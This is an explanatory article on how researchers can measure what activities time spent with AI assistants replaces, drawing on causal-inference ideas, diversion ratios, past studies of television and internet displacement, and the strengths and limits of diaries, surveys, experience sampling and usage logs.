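# Measuring what time with an AI assistant replaces in a user's life

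## What does it mean for an AI assistant to displace something?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer questions, draft text, write code and hold conversations. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots, including roughly a quarter who used them daily. The time people spend with chatbots once went to other things. Researchers use the term displacement for a reduction in one activity caused by the time or reliance a person gives to another, and they earlier applied it to television and the internet. An evening with a chatbot might displace a television programme, a web search, a call to a friend or some sleep.

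Whether losing that activity matters and what a developer should do about it are two further questions. Someone who swaps an hour of television for an hour with a chatbot may be better or worse off. Both questions are hard to answer usefully without knowing what the person gave up, which is harder to find out than it seems.

### The day that did not happen

Suppose a woman spends twenty minutes one evening asking an assistant about a rash, then goes to bed. Displacement is the difference between that evening and the one she would have had without the assistant, with the same rash and the same tiredness. The counterfactual activity is what she would have done instead. Her previous evening is a poor guide to it because she had no rash then, and so is the evening of a neighbour who never uses AI, because the neighbour is a different person.

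Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, sets out the general form of this comparison. Let $Y_t(u)$ be the outcome for person $u$ under a treatment (here, a day with the assistant) and $Y_c(u)$ the outcome for the same person under a control condition (the same day without it). If the outcome is minutes of conversation with other people, the assistant's effect on this person is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

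Only one of the two days happens, so nobody can observe both. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Better instruments do not solve it, because even a perfect record of the woman's evening covers only the day that happened.

Researchers usually get around this problem by estimating the average effect across many people instead of the effect on each person. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, $E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$, and those two averages can come from different people. A researcher can take several thousand users and randomly choose half of them to lose the assistant for a while. Because the choice is unrelated to who is lonely, busy or short of sleep, with enough people the group without the assistant shows what the other group's days would have looked like without it, on average. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people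 who chose not to doesn't provide this assurance. If lonely people turn to chatbots more often, users will have fewer conversations with other people than non-users do, even if chatbots have no effect on anyone.

The drawback of an average is that it may describe nobody. Holland points out that when effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully estimated. This could be a problem when measuring displacement. If an assistant reduces conversation by ten minutes a day for half its users and increases it by ten minutes for the other half, the average effect is zero.

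### Where the minutes go

A day has 1,440 minutes. If a record gives every minute exactly one primary activity, then any change in how a person spends the day has to balance:

$$\sum_j \Delta_j = 0,$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in minutes of activity $j$. This is the time-budget identity. It covers primary activities only (someone who chats with an assistant while the television is on has a primary and a secondary activity, and adding up both would give a day longer than 24 hours).

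The identity guarantees that minutes of assistant use come from somewhere. To describe where, researchers can borrow the diversion ratio from the economics of mergers. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define it as the fraction of customers leaving one product after a price rise who switch to a particular substitute; competition authorities use it to judge how closely two sellers compete. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, count minutes where the older definition counts customers. Applied to an assistant, the ratio for activity $j$ is

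$$D_j = \frac{\text{minutes gained by activity } j}{\text{minutes of assistant use removed}}.$$

A usage cap limits minutes or messages, which reduces use without ending it. If a cap removes 20 minutes of AI use a day, television might gain 8 minutes, web search 5, conversation 4 and sleep 3, so that the changes sum to zero (−20 + 8 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 0). The diversion ratios would then be 0.40 for television, 0.25 for search, 0.20 for conversation and 0.15 for sleep, which sum to 1. A ratio of 0.20 for conversation means that, at this rate, each hour of AI use removed adds 12 minutes of conversation.

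Goodman and colleagues estimated such ratios for Facebook. They tracked the phones of 3,500 users and offered a random half of them $4 for each hour they cut their Facebook use below a baseline. The payments cut Facebook use by 56 minutes a day relative to the control group. About 22 of those minutes (39%) went to time off the phone, 31 (55%) to apps other than social networks, and 3 (6%) to Instagram and Snapchat. These ratios also sum to 1, but they do so by construction, so the sum is not evidence of accuracy. "Off the phone" covers all time the monitoring app did not record, including time on a laptop as well as dinner and sleep. Goodman and colleagues also worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, in an antitrust case where Meta argued that Facebook competes with a wide range of activities, which is a reason to want other evidence. In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*,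 Aridor (2025) blocked Instagram or YouTube on participants' Android phones and likewise found that time moved to several kinds of app and substantially to activities away from screens.

### When the assistant saves time

So far we have assumed that each minute of AI use replaces a minute of something else. But people often use an assistant, unlike television, to finish a job sooner.

Suppose a user has to do a task that takes 10 minutes with AI and 25 without. Taking the assistant away removes 10 minutes of AI use and adds 25 minutes of work by hand, so the other 15 minutes have to come from another activity, such as leisure. The changes in time still sum to zero (−10 + 25 − 15 = 0), and the diversion ratios, 2.5 for the task done by hand and −1.5 for leisure, still sum to 1. The ratio for leisure is negative because the assistant had been freeing time for it. An assistant can therefore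 either displace an activity or free time for it, and a diversion ratio can't always be read as a share because it can be negative or greater than 1.

An assistant can displace an activity and make room for it on the same day. If the two examples are combined, and the leisure in the second is television, removing 30 minutes of AI use gives television 8 minutes and takes away 15, a net loss of 7. A researcher who saw only the total would conclude that the assistant had made room for television, and would miss the 8 minutes it displaced. If the user would have skipped the task without AI, the total changes because there is no work by hand to fit in, and 10 minutes become free.

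There is some evidence that time-saving matters at home. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the leisure share of browsing time by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive online tasks, ChatGPT included, stayed the same. Their reading is that households got more done in the same productive time, and they put the gain in efficiency at 76% to 176%. (The 25-minute task cut to 10 would be a gain of 150%.)

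The time-budget identity complicates this reading, though. If leisure browsing grew and productive browsing did not shrink, the extra minutes came from outside the browser, and the data don't cover phones or offline life. ChatGPT may have shortened chores that the households used to do on paper or by telephone, or the extra browsing may have displaced sleep. The efficiency figure comes from a model of how households divide their time, because browsing records don't measure how much the households got done.

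### Purposes, habits and the last minute

An AI assistant can displace the time a user spends on an activity, and it can also displace the purpose the activity served. The second is functional displacement, which can happen whether or not the time changes. For example, a man who used to ask a friend for advice about his job may start asking an assistant instead, but still see the friend for an hour every Sunday. They talk for as long as before, but the friend is no longer his adviser. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse effect in some people who gave up AI for two weeks and took their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues.

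Time can also move between activities that serve largely different purposes. In the Facebook experiment, games gained about 8 minutes a day, more than twice the combined gain of Instagram and Snapchat, although games are a poor way to keep in touch with family. Goodman and colleagues explain this partly by people's tendency to spread spare time over activities they already do a lot. A diversion ratio is therefore weak evidence about function. For example, a high ratio from AI to television would not show that people had been using the assistant for entertainment.

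The answer also depends on how much use the comparison removes. The alternative to a single conversation may be a web search, while the alternative to two years of regular use might be consulting a colleague every week or learning a skill. *Drivers of Digital Attention* (Aridor, 2022) found that people whose phones had blocked Instagram continued to use it less after the block ended. This undermines the design in which each person spends a week without the product and then a week with it, serving as their own comparison. That design requires what Holland calls causal transience, meaning that the first condition has no effect on the second, and people with habits often will not meet this requirement. A short trial may also miss much of what a long habit has displaced, because a user who has stopped asking friends questions will not go back to all of them within two weeks.

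Even within one day, different minutes with an assistant can replace different things. Suppose someone spends five minutes using an assistant to repair a spreadsheet and later, close to midnight, spends fifteen minutes on idle chat. A cap of five minutes removes the chat and may return some sleep. A total ban also removes the spreadsheet help and may reduce sleep, because the repair now takes half an hour. Conlon and Mortimer show that ordinary markets have a similar gap between the last unit and the average unit. In their data on car purchases, estimates based on removing a model entirely understated the switch to buying no car by around 30%, compared with estimates based on a small price rise, which moves only buyers who were already close to leaving. We therefore can't infer the effect of a ban from a diversion ratio measured under a cap, or vice versa.

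### Standard deviation units

Some outcomes in this field, such as loneliness, have no natural unit like the minute, so studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD). They divide the difference between the groups by how much people ordinarily differ on the measure. If daily conversation time has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, a gain of 4 minutes is 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped measure, an effect of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues report is about this large.

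SD units let a reader compare effects measured on different scales, but they depend on who took part. The same 4 minutes would be 0.2 SD in a group whose conversation time varied half as much. An effect in SD units must also be converted to minutes before it can be used in a diversion ratio, which needs minutes in both the numerator and the denominator.

### What people use assistants for

The alternative to a conversation with an assistant depends heavily on the conversation's purpose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans up to mid-2025. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them. The share of use unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, divides messages differently: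 49% ask for information or advice, 40% ask for a piece of work such as a draft or a plan, and 11% are personal reflection, exploration or play.

Surveys count people where the ChatGPT study counts messages. These are the shares of American adults who ever use chatbots for each purpose, from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), with the age breakdown from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026):

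| Purpose | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% | 54% | 20% |
| Tasks at work (employed adults) | 38% | 41% | 18% |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% | 33% | 7% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 24% | 34% | 5% |
| Medical advice | 20% | 27% | 11% |
| Diet and fitness information | 20% | 30% | 7% |
| News | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 2% |
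| Companionship | 4% | 7% | 1% |

Counting messages and counting people can give quite different impressions, because a purpose that is rare among messages can still matter to many people. Relationships and personal reflection account for only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, according to Chatterji and colleagues (quoted in Zhao and colleagues). But one in ten adults has used a chatbot for emotional support, or about one in five chatbot users.

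Someone who asks an assistant a coding question might otherwise have searched the documentation, asked a colleague or left the bug unfixed. A user who confides in it at one in the morning might otherwise have talked to a friend, written in a diary or slept. In the Harvard Gazette's *The fear*, David Deming, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, says information seeking is "basically the same thing as Google search". That is a sensible guess about what much of this use replaces, but the study did not measure it.

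It also could not have done so from messages alone. Blank and colleagues note that AI companies have rich data on what people do inside chatbots but little on the rest of their lives. In Holland's terms, a conversation log covers only the day with the assistant. The message sent at one in the morning would have the same time stamp, topic and length whether its sender would otherwise have been asleep, on the phone to a sister or lying awake.

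## What did television and the internet replace?

In the 1950s, researchers could find many people without television, because transmitters reached some towns years after others and many families had not yet bought a set. They could use those people's days to estimate how viewers would have spent their time without television. Most of the older evidence on displacement comes from such comparisons, first for television and later for the internet. The comparisons are reliable only to the extent that people with the new medium are otherwise similar to people without it.

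### Viewers and future viewers

Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince (1958), in *Television and the Child*, tested 4,500 schoolchildren in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They did most of the work in 1955, when the BBC ran Britain's only channel. They paired each child who had a television at home with one who had none, matching on sex, age, intelligence and social class, which left 1,854 children aged 10–11 or 13–14. For a week, each child kept a diary of everything they did between leaving school and going to bed. The researchers had not yet mentioned television, so the children had no reason to exaggerate or understate their viewing.

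Matching controls only for the characteristics researchers match on. The viewers went to Sunday school less regularly than the children without television, but television was not necessarily the cause. Himmelweit and colleagues tested 2,200 children in Norwich before a new transmitter opened there, when almost no family owned a television. A year later, they compared the children whose families had since bought one with matched children whose families had not, 370 in all. The future viewers had already been going to Sunday school less often before their families bought televisions.

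Selection can also hide an effect. Children who later became television viewers already listened to more radio and read more comics than other children, so comparing the two groups only after the televisions arrived would have understated how much the viewers gave up.

Viewers watched television for 11 to 13 hours a week, and radio listening fell the most. Only half of the older viewers and a third of the younger ones still listened to the radio, for about an hour a week. Younger children continued to go to the cinema less than before, while adolescents soon returned to their earlier level. Time spent on homework hardly changed. Viewers went to bed up to twenty minutes later, but non-viewers spent longer reading or playing in bed, so both groups slept for about the same amount of time.

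Book reading fell and then, according to Himmelweit and colleagues, recovered within a few years. The recovery is less certain than the fall because the Norwich study lasted only a year. The evidence on later years comes from comparing families who had owned a television for at least three years with families who had bought one recently. The two groups may have differed in other ways, as early buyers in Norwich did.

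### Which activities give way

Himmelweit and colleagues explained the pattern with three principles. The best known, functional similarity, is that children most readily give up activities that meet the same needs as television but meet them less well. Ten-year-olds went to the cinema for entertainment, which television provided free at home, but fourteen-year-olds also went to meet friends away from their families, which television could not offer.

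People also give up unstructured time before organized time. Viewers spent less time hanging around with other children, but they visited friends as often as before. Finally, some activities survive by becoming more specialized. Viewers who kept listening to the radio used it for sports commentary, discussions and music, and watched plays on television instead.

The principle of functional similarity can easily become circular. If we decide that the cinema served a different purpose for adolescents because they kept going, no result could count against the principle. Himmelweit and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they explain changes in reading. They suggest that reading fell because books and television at first seemed to offer similar satisfactions, and that it recovered because television could not match the variety of books. A proper test would establish what people use each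 activity for before the new medium arrives, and then predict which activities will lose time to it.

Even where the principle holds, it may explain only a small part of the time television took. In 1965 the Hungarian researcher Alexander Szalai organized a project, published as *The Use of Time* (1972), in which people in twelve countries on both sides of the Iron Curtain kept diaries of a whole day. Television owners spent about 60% less time listening to the radio than people without a set, 53% less at the cinema and 30% less reading books and magazines. Together these differences came to about two and a half hours a week, while owners watched television for about ten. Owners also spent about two and a half hours less per week on social life outside the home, and nearly four hours less on sleep, grooming, gardening, laundry and similar activities, which have little in common with watching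 television.

So an activity can lose most of its own time and still supply only a small part of what the new medium takes. But Szalai's comparison relied on a single survey of each person, so it has the weakness seen in Norwich. The pattern remained after adjustment for age and education, but owners and non-owners could have differed in many other ways. In the United States, 95% of households already had a set, so the American non-owners were an unusual group.

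Treating television as a single activity may also be a mistake. In *How Young Children Spend Their Time*, children who spent more time on educational activities, social interaction or video games watched less entertainment television. Time spent watching educational programmes was unrelated to time spent on anything else.

### A ban, a town and some mountains

Researchers can get around the differences between families by studying people who lacked television for reasons outside their control. According to Nixon's *The devil in the black box*, South Africa's government kept television out for political reasons until 1976, by which time more than 130 nations had a service. Diana Mutz, Donald Roberts and Daan van Vuuren (1993) used the late start to study television's influence on how children spent their time. Families' habits didn't cause the ban, which removes one source of bias. But a national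 launch leaves few places to compare with, and the Soweto uprising also happened in 1976, so changes in children's lives that were unrelated to television could look like its effects.

A Canadian study dealt with this by adding comparison towns. In 1973 Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues visited a town they called Notel just before television reached it, and again after it arrived. McMillen retells the story in *The Town Without Television*. The researchers also studied two communities that already had television, to help detect changes happening everywhere. But only one town went from no television to some. If its main employer had closed or its best sports coach had moved away between the two visits, the researchers could have mistaken the result for an effect of television.

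In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that television had played a major part in Americans' declining participation in social groups. Olken (2009) points out in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that Putnam's only causal evidence was Williams's study of one town.

Olken's study covers about 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Mountains block the signal to some villages but not to others in the same district, so the number of channels a village receives depends largely on terrain. To check that reception was unrelated to how sociable the villages already were, he compared it with 24 village characteristics, including the social groups recorded in 1990, before private television began. He found no clear relationship after dropping two outlying subdistricts out of 155.

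Each extra channel was associated with 14 more minutes a day of television and radio, about 7% fewer social groups in the village and 11% lower attendance at group meetings. The share of people who said that others can generally be trusted, which averaged 25%, was about 4 percentage points lower with each extra channel. Informal visits between neighbours did not rise to make up for the lost meetings. Olken also compared places across Indonesia before and after private television arrived, and again found that people took part in fewer groups where more channels had become available.

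The main limitation is that Olken could not separate the effects of television and radio, because their signals travel together. People can also listen to the radio while doing something else, so 14 more minutes of media need not replace 14 minutes of other activities. The result may not apply to other places. In England, children's average viewing stayed about the same when a second channel was added.

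The lost meetings also account for little of the time. An average adult went to about 11 meetings in three months, so an 11% fall is roughly one meeting. Over the same three months, 14 minutes a day comes to about 21 hours. Most of those hours must have come from activities Olken did not measure, or overlapped with them. Lost time doesn't obviously explain the lower trust, and Olken concludes that the broadcasts changed attitudes as well.

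The loss of the groups themselves may matter more than the minutes. Many of them ran a shared savings fund, and the number of groups that did so fell by about 14% with each extra channel. When such a group closes, even villagers who never watch television lose it, and taking away one former member's television would not bring it back.

Television may not have left the villages worse off. Olken had data on road projects in the same villages, and attendance at the meetings that planned and monitored them was about 3% lower for each extra channel. But he found no less discussion at the meetings and no more theft of project funds.

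### The internet paradox and its reversal

*Internet paradox* (Kraut and colleagues, 1998), the first well-known study of home internet use, followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one to two years online, in the mid-1990s. It reported that people who used the internet more went on to have smaller local social circles and lower psychological well-being. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet heavily to communicate, which is usually good for them. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) describes the effects as "small but reliable".

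Everyone in the study had internet access, so it compared heavier users with lighter ones. Following people over time helps establish which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. Someone who has just changed schools or fallen ill may go online more and then lose touch with friends, without the extra time online causing the loss of contact.

After three years, the same team followed up 208 people from the larger group that the project had put online, which included those 169 people. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut and colleagues, 2002) reported that the negative effects had dissipated, except for higher stress. Team members told Carnegie Mellon News (2001) that they were not sure why stress was the exception. The researchers also surveyed 406 people who had bought a new computer or television in 1998–99. In this sample, internet use generally went with more social involvement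 and greater well-being. Extraverts and people with more social support gained the most, while introverts and people with less support tended to do worse. The researchers called this a "rich get richer" pattern.

There are several possible reasons for the reversal. The participants had become more experienced and had changed how they used the internet. The internet had changed too, and by 1998 a new user was much more likely to find friends and relatives online. The first result may also have been partly chance, since it was small and came from 73 households. If changes in the internet explain the reversal, the 1998 paper may have been right about 1995 but already out of date when it appeared.

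Novelty could produce a similar pattern in time use. In *Television use by different generations of Internet users*, Van Bergen and van Niekerk (2005) found that people watched less television after they first got internet access, but returned to their previous level within one or two years. A six-month study of new users would have found displacement, but it would have been wrong to assume that the displacement would last.

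By then some researchers thought that heavy internet users might be more sociable than other people. Jonathan Gershuny studied diaries that the same British people kept in different years, which is better than a single comparison of users with non-users. In *The Social Net*, a Science News article, he suggested that "the Internet makes going out more efficient", because people can arrange evenings with friends more easily. The article notes that his results don't establish that the internet made anyone more sociable. Outgoing people may do more of everything, including going online.

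Heavy use does not always go with an active social life. The 30% of English children who watched the most television still listened to the radio and went to the cinema, but their teachers often described them as shy and retiring. Himmelweit and colleagues thought insecurity was more likely to cause heavy viewing than to result from it, although they suspected that viewing made it worse.

### A minute online

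Diaries seemed to offer a more direct answer, because they record time online and time with other people on the same day. Nie, Hillygus and Erbring (2008) used them in *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* to support a "hydraulic" theory, in which time online competes with time spent face to face. According to an account of the work from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2002), internet use at home had a strong negative relationship with time spent with friends and family, while use at work had none. Weekend use was also more closely related to lost time with them than weekday use was.

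The difference between home and work fits displacement, since someone online at the office would not have spent that hour with family anyway, but it also fits other explanations. Someone whose friends cancel dinner on Saturday may spend the evening online at home, and the diary would look the same as if the internet had kept them from going out.

Wallsten (2013), in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, produced the most detailed estimates. He used about 124,000 diaries from the American Time Use Survey, each covering one person's day between 2003 and 2011. For each activity $j$ he estimated an equation of the form

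$$\text{minutes}_{ij} = \beta_j\,\text{online}_i + \gamma_j X_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\text{online}_i$ is person $i$'s minutes of online leisure, $X_i$ holds characteristics such as age, income, employment and the day of the week, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. A coefficient $\beta_j$ of −0.12 means that, among otherwise similar people, an extra hour online went with about 7 fewer minutes of that activity. The table sets the main estimates beside the share of an average day that each activity takes up.

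| Activity | Minutes on an average day | Share of the day | Change per extra minute online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care, mostly sleep | 565 | 39% | −0.12 |
| Leisure | 270 | 19% | −0.29 |
| *of which television and films* | about 165 | 11% | −0.12 |
| *of which socializing* | about 40 | 3% | −0.05 |
| *of which relaxing and thinking* | about 18 | 1% | −0.04 |
| Work | 208 | 14% | −0.27 |
| Household activities | 110 | 8% | −0.07 |

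Because the day has a fixed number of hours, the coefficients for all the activities in the survey must sum to about −1, so mostly negative coefficients are not evidence of displacement. The useful information is in how the losses are distributed across activities.

If online leisure drew evenly on the rest of the day, each activity would lose time roughly in proportion to its share of the day. Television loses almost exactly its share, which counts against the idea that similar activities lose most. Socializing loses about twice its share, and the category "relaxing and thinking" loses about three times its share, as we would expect if unstructured time is displaced first. Sleep and other personal care lose much less than their share. The benchmark is rough, since people are not equally free to go online at every hour, but it is a better guide than the raw coefficients.

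The averages also hide differences by age. Among people aged 15 to 19, each minute online was associated with 0.30 fewer minutes of education. There was no detectable relationship among people over 50, partly because few of them are studying.

Wallsten warns that these are correlations and gives the example of people who go online because they can't sleep. The figure for work has a similar problem. Someone on holiday or off sick does no work and has more time for the internet, and controlling for the day of the week doesn't account for this.

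Forman (2015), in *Comment on "What Are We Not Doing When We Are Online?"*, adds that the survey captures only a fraction of online time. The survey classifies activities largely without regard to the device used, so it counts an online film as television and puts email and games in separate categories. The remaining online leisure averaged 13 minutes a day, while another estimate Forman cites puts home internet use at 13.8 hours a week, or nearly two hours a day. The online activities left out of the 13 minutes may well displace different things from those included.

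### What carries over to AI assistants

People who take up assistants early probably differ from those who don't, as the first television families did. Comparing users with non-users would then have the Sunday-school problem. It will be harder to solve with a study like the one in Norwich, because assistants did not arrive one area at a time as television did with each new transmitter. The reversal in Pittsburgh is a reason to be careful with any result from a product's first years, especially when the product changes as quickly as AI does.

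The minute-for-minute figures apply much less well to AI assistants. Television and the online leisure Wallsten studied mostly competed for people's free time, whereas an assistant can also save them time. The television studies don't show what people do with time they save.

If functional similarity holds for assistants, they should reduce web searches, visits to reference sites and requests for help from other people more than they reduce television viewing. Consistent with this, some people who gave up AI for two weeks took their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues. But a question to a colleague may take two minutes, so an assistant could replace nearly all such questions in an office and barely change how anyone spends their time. Similarly, radio lost most of its listeners to television, but the time they stopped spending on radio accounted for only a small part of the time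 spent watching television.

Like the Javanese savings groups, asking for help may depend on enough people keeping it up. If most people in an office stop asking each other questions, a new employee who never uses AI may find that nobody expects to be asked. An experiment that took the assistant away from one person at a time wouldn't detect this effect, because everyone else in the office would still have theirs.

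## How can a person's use of time be measured?

Wallsten's diaries covered only a fraction of the time people spent online. Any study of displacement can run into this problem, because it needs records of both what people do with the assistant and what they do with the rest of their day. Software can record much of their use of the assistant, but researchers usually have to ask people about the rest, and people are often poor judges of how they spend their time.

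### Yesterday's diary

A time-use diary is a record of everything a person did over a day, with start and end times. The American Time Use Survey, which Wallsten used, collects its diaries by telephone. An interviewer asks one person per household what they did from 4 a.m. the previous day until 4 a.m. on the day of the call, for how long, where and with whom. The interviewer then codes the answers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS Activity Coding Lexicons and Coding Manuals* describes a scheme of 17 broad categories with two levels of subcategories, in which every activity has a six-digit code. For example, sleeping is 010101 and sleeplessness is 010102. Researchers get one file that lists each person's activities and another that lists who was with them.

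A diary has two advantages over other ways of asking people about their time. It covers a particular day, so nobody has to work out an average, and the activities have to fill exactly 24 hours, so a person who overstates one must understate another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics discards interviews with fewer than five activities, or with more than three hours that the respondent can't or won't describe.

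Diaries record brief activities poorly. People remember a morning as work and leave out the ten minutes they spent on something else. The American survey also records only one activity at a time, apart from childcare. A single day is weak evidence of one person's habits, although thousands of single days give a good average for a population. It isn't clear how accurately people remember the times they report. Williams and Kaplan (2024), in *Note to Reviewer*, set out a plan to study this for the bureau.

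### Asking directly

Asking people how many hours a week they usually spend on an activity is cheaper than having them keep a diary. The UN Statistics Division's *Guide to Producing Statistics on Time Use* calls these "stylized questions" and treats them as the main alternative to a diary. To answer one, a person has to recall many occasions, decide which of them count and estimate an average. A person's answers for all activities may not add up to the 168 hours in a week.

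In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) compared how much people said they used phones, computers and online services with the logs kept by those devices and services. They pooled 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 people, mostly about phone use. The average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, where 1 would mean that reports rose exactly in line with logs. In another 49 comparisons, of group averages, only three reported averages fell within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. Overall, people reported 21% more use than the logs showed, but the confidence interval ran from 6% too little to 54% too much, so we can't say that people generally overstate their use.

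A correlation of 0.38 is a serious problem for studies of displacement. Suppose that reported use $R$ equals true use $T$ plus an error that is unrelated to anything else, and that logs measure true use correctly. If each extra minute of AI use changes conversation by $\beta$ minutes, a regression on reported use will find, on average,

$$\beta \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)} = \beta r^2,$$

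where $r$ is the correlation between reports and logs. With $r = 0.38$, $r^2$ is about 0.14. A true loss of 12 minutes of conversation per hour of AI use would look like a loss of less than 2 minutes.

Errors in self-reported use are probably not random. Parry and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy depended on how much people used the medium, and one in which it was related to their well-being. If lonely people overstate their AI use more than others do, reported use will correlate with loneliness even when logged use does not.

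Some surveys ask people what AI has changed instead of measuring the hours they spend on each activity. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing since they began using AI at work, while most reported no change in collaboration. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) asked workers how much time AI saves them, and a third of workers both used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more.

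Survey questions about how much time AI saved are hard to answer because a worker has to know how long the job would have taken without it. The totals can also depend on a few answers. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9% of workers who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If many of them were guessing, the total could be badly wrong.

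### Asking in the moment

Experience sampling avoids most of the memory problem by sending people short surveys during daily life about the present moment or the same day. In a typical design, participants get phone alerts at random times and report what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. If people are cooking in 5% of these reports, they spend roughly 5% of the sampled hours cooking.

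Prompting people at random times to ask what they are doing works much better for groups than for individuals when an activity is rare. Suppose someone uses an assistant for half an hour of a 16-hour waking day. Each prompt then has a 1 in 32 chance of landing on AI use. Six prompts a day for a week would land on it 1.3 times on average, and would miss it entirely for about a quarter of such users. A thousand such users would provide about 1,300 reports of AI use, which is plenty for estimating the group's average.

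A bigger worry is that people tend to ignore phone prompts when they are driving or deep in conversation with a friend, so the method can miss time that an assistant might displace. Frequent prompts may also change how people spend the day.

The day reconstruction method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues introduced in 2004, is meant to collect similar information in one sitting. Participants divide the previous day into episodes and note when each one started and ended. For each episode, they then report where they were, who was there, what they were doing and how they felt. Reconstructing the episode first is supposed to help them recall how they felt. The first study used about 900 employed women in Texas, whose episodes lasted around an hour on average. An episode that long could include several conversations with an AI assistant, and the participant might not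 mention any of them.

Surveys can use part of this design. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Expanded Time Use Survey Planned* (2011), the Bureau of Labor Statistics proposed asking diary respondents how they felt during three randomly chosen activities and whether they had interacted with anyone. This adds less work than asking about every activity, but the random selection would rarely include a brief use of AI.

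### Logs and locations

Phone and browser logs require almost no effort from participants, who only have to install some software. The logs list apps or websites with times. The Facebook experiment by Goodman and colleagues and the study of household browsing by Blank and colleagues both relied on records like these.

Parry and colleagues think logs are more reliable than self-reports, but they list several ways logs can fail. Software may count an app running in the background as active use, or miss a second device. People may also behave differently because they know they are being tracked. AI use is also difficult to log because a log may show that a word processor was open for an hour without showing whether the person used the assistant inside it.

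Telemetry, meaning usage data recorded by the product, can measure time spent with an assistant, but someone has to decide what counts as a minute of use. Suppose a user sends messages at 9:00, 9:02, 9:14 and 9:15. If a session ends after 5 minutes without a message, the user counts as active for 3 minutes (9:00–9:02 and 9:14–9:15). If it ends after 15 minutes without a message, the user counts as active for all 15. The user might have spent the 12 minutes between the second and third messages reading a long answer or making coffee. Agents make use harder to measure, because they can work on a task for an hour while the user is asleep.

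*AI, household time, and productivity* (Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell, 2026) describes how Google's ATLAS data allow comparisons between shares of Gemini conversations and shares of time in American diaries. But conversations vary in length, so counting them doesn't measure how much time people spend on them.

Location data can help measure the time people spend away from screens. Software identifies where a phone stopped and matches each stop to a home, a workplace or another nearby place. In *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided each day into half-hour slots and compared phone records from roughly 760,000 users in Phoenix, Boston and New York with diaries from the same areas. The two sources differed noticeably in how they showed people dividing their time between home, work and other places.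 Positions can drift, software can pick the wrong building, and phone samples may include too few older and poorer people. Reweighting the phone data to resemble the census and the diaries reduced the average gap by only about 10%.

Even a perfect location record would be little use for most of the questions here. It would show that someone went out for the evening, but not whether someone at home was sleeping, arguing, watching television or chatting with an assistant.

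### Why AI use is hard to record

AI use has nearly every property that makes an activity hard to measure. Many episodes are short. Several often interrupt the same task, so the user remembers the task but forgets the interruptions. AI use can also be a secondary activity, done alongside something else.

People also use AI without noticing it. Companies have built assistants into search engines and office software, and a person who reads an AI summary above the search results may not think of that as using AI. A group of statistical experts convened by the International Telecommunication Union concluded in the *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025) that general AI use is hard to measure by asking people. They advised that surveys cover only conscious use and ask about specific activities, since people may not know what counts as "AI". *Measuring How People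 Use AI* (Attwenger, 2024) notes that a similar restriction, asking only about generative AI, can miss AI-powered search because users don't recognize it.

The following extract is invented. It follows the woman with the rash through four hours of her evening.

| Time | Main activity | Second activity | Company | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:30–19:10 | Cooking | Radio | Partner | 2 min, replacing an ingredient |
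| 19:10–19:40 | Eating dinner | Talking | Partner | None |
| 19:40–20:30 | Writing a report for work | None | Alone | 12 min in total, assistant in the word processor |
| 20:30–21:50 | Watching television | Planning a holiday | Partner | 15 min, chatbot on phone |
| 21:50–22:10 | Asking a chatbot about a rash | None | Alone | 20 min |
| 22:10–22:30 | Talking on the phone | Tidying | Sister, by phone | None |

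She used AI for 49 minutes, but it was her main activity for only 20. A diary that lacked the last column and recorded only one activity at a time would miss the other 29 minutes. It might also miss the 20, because an interviewer coding her evening by purpose could reasonably code the time she spent on the rash as health-related self-care (010301), which would leave no AI use in the record.

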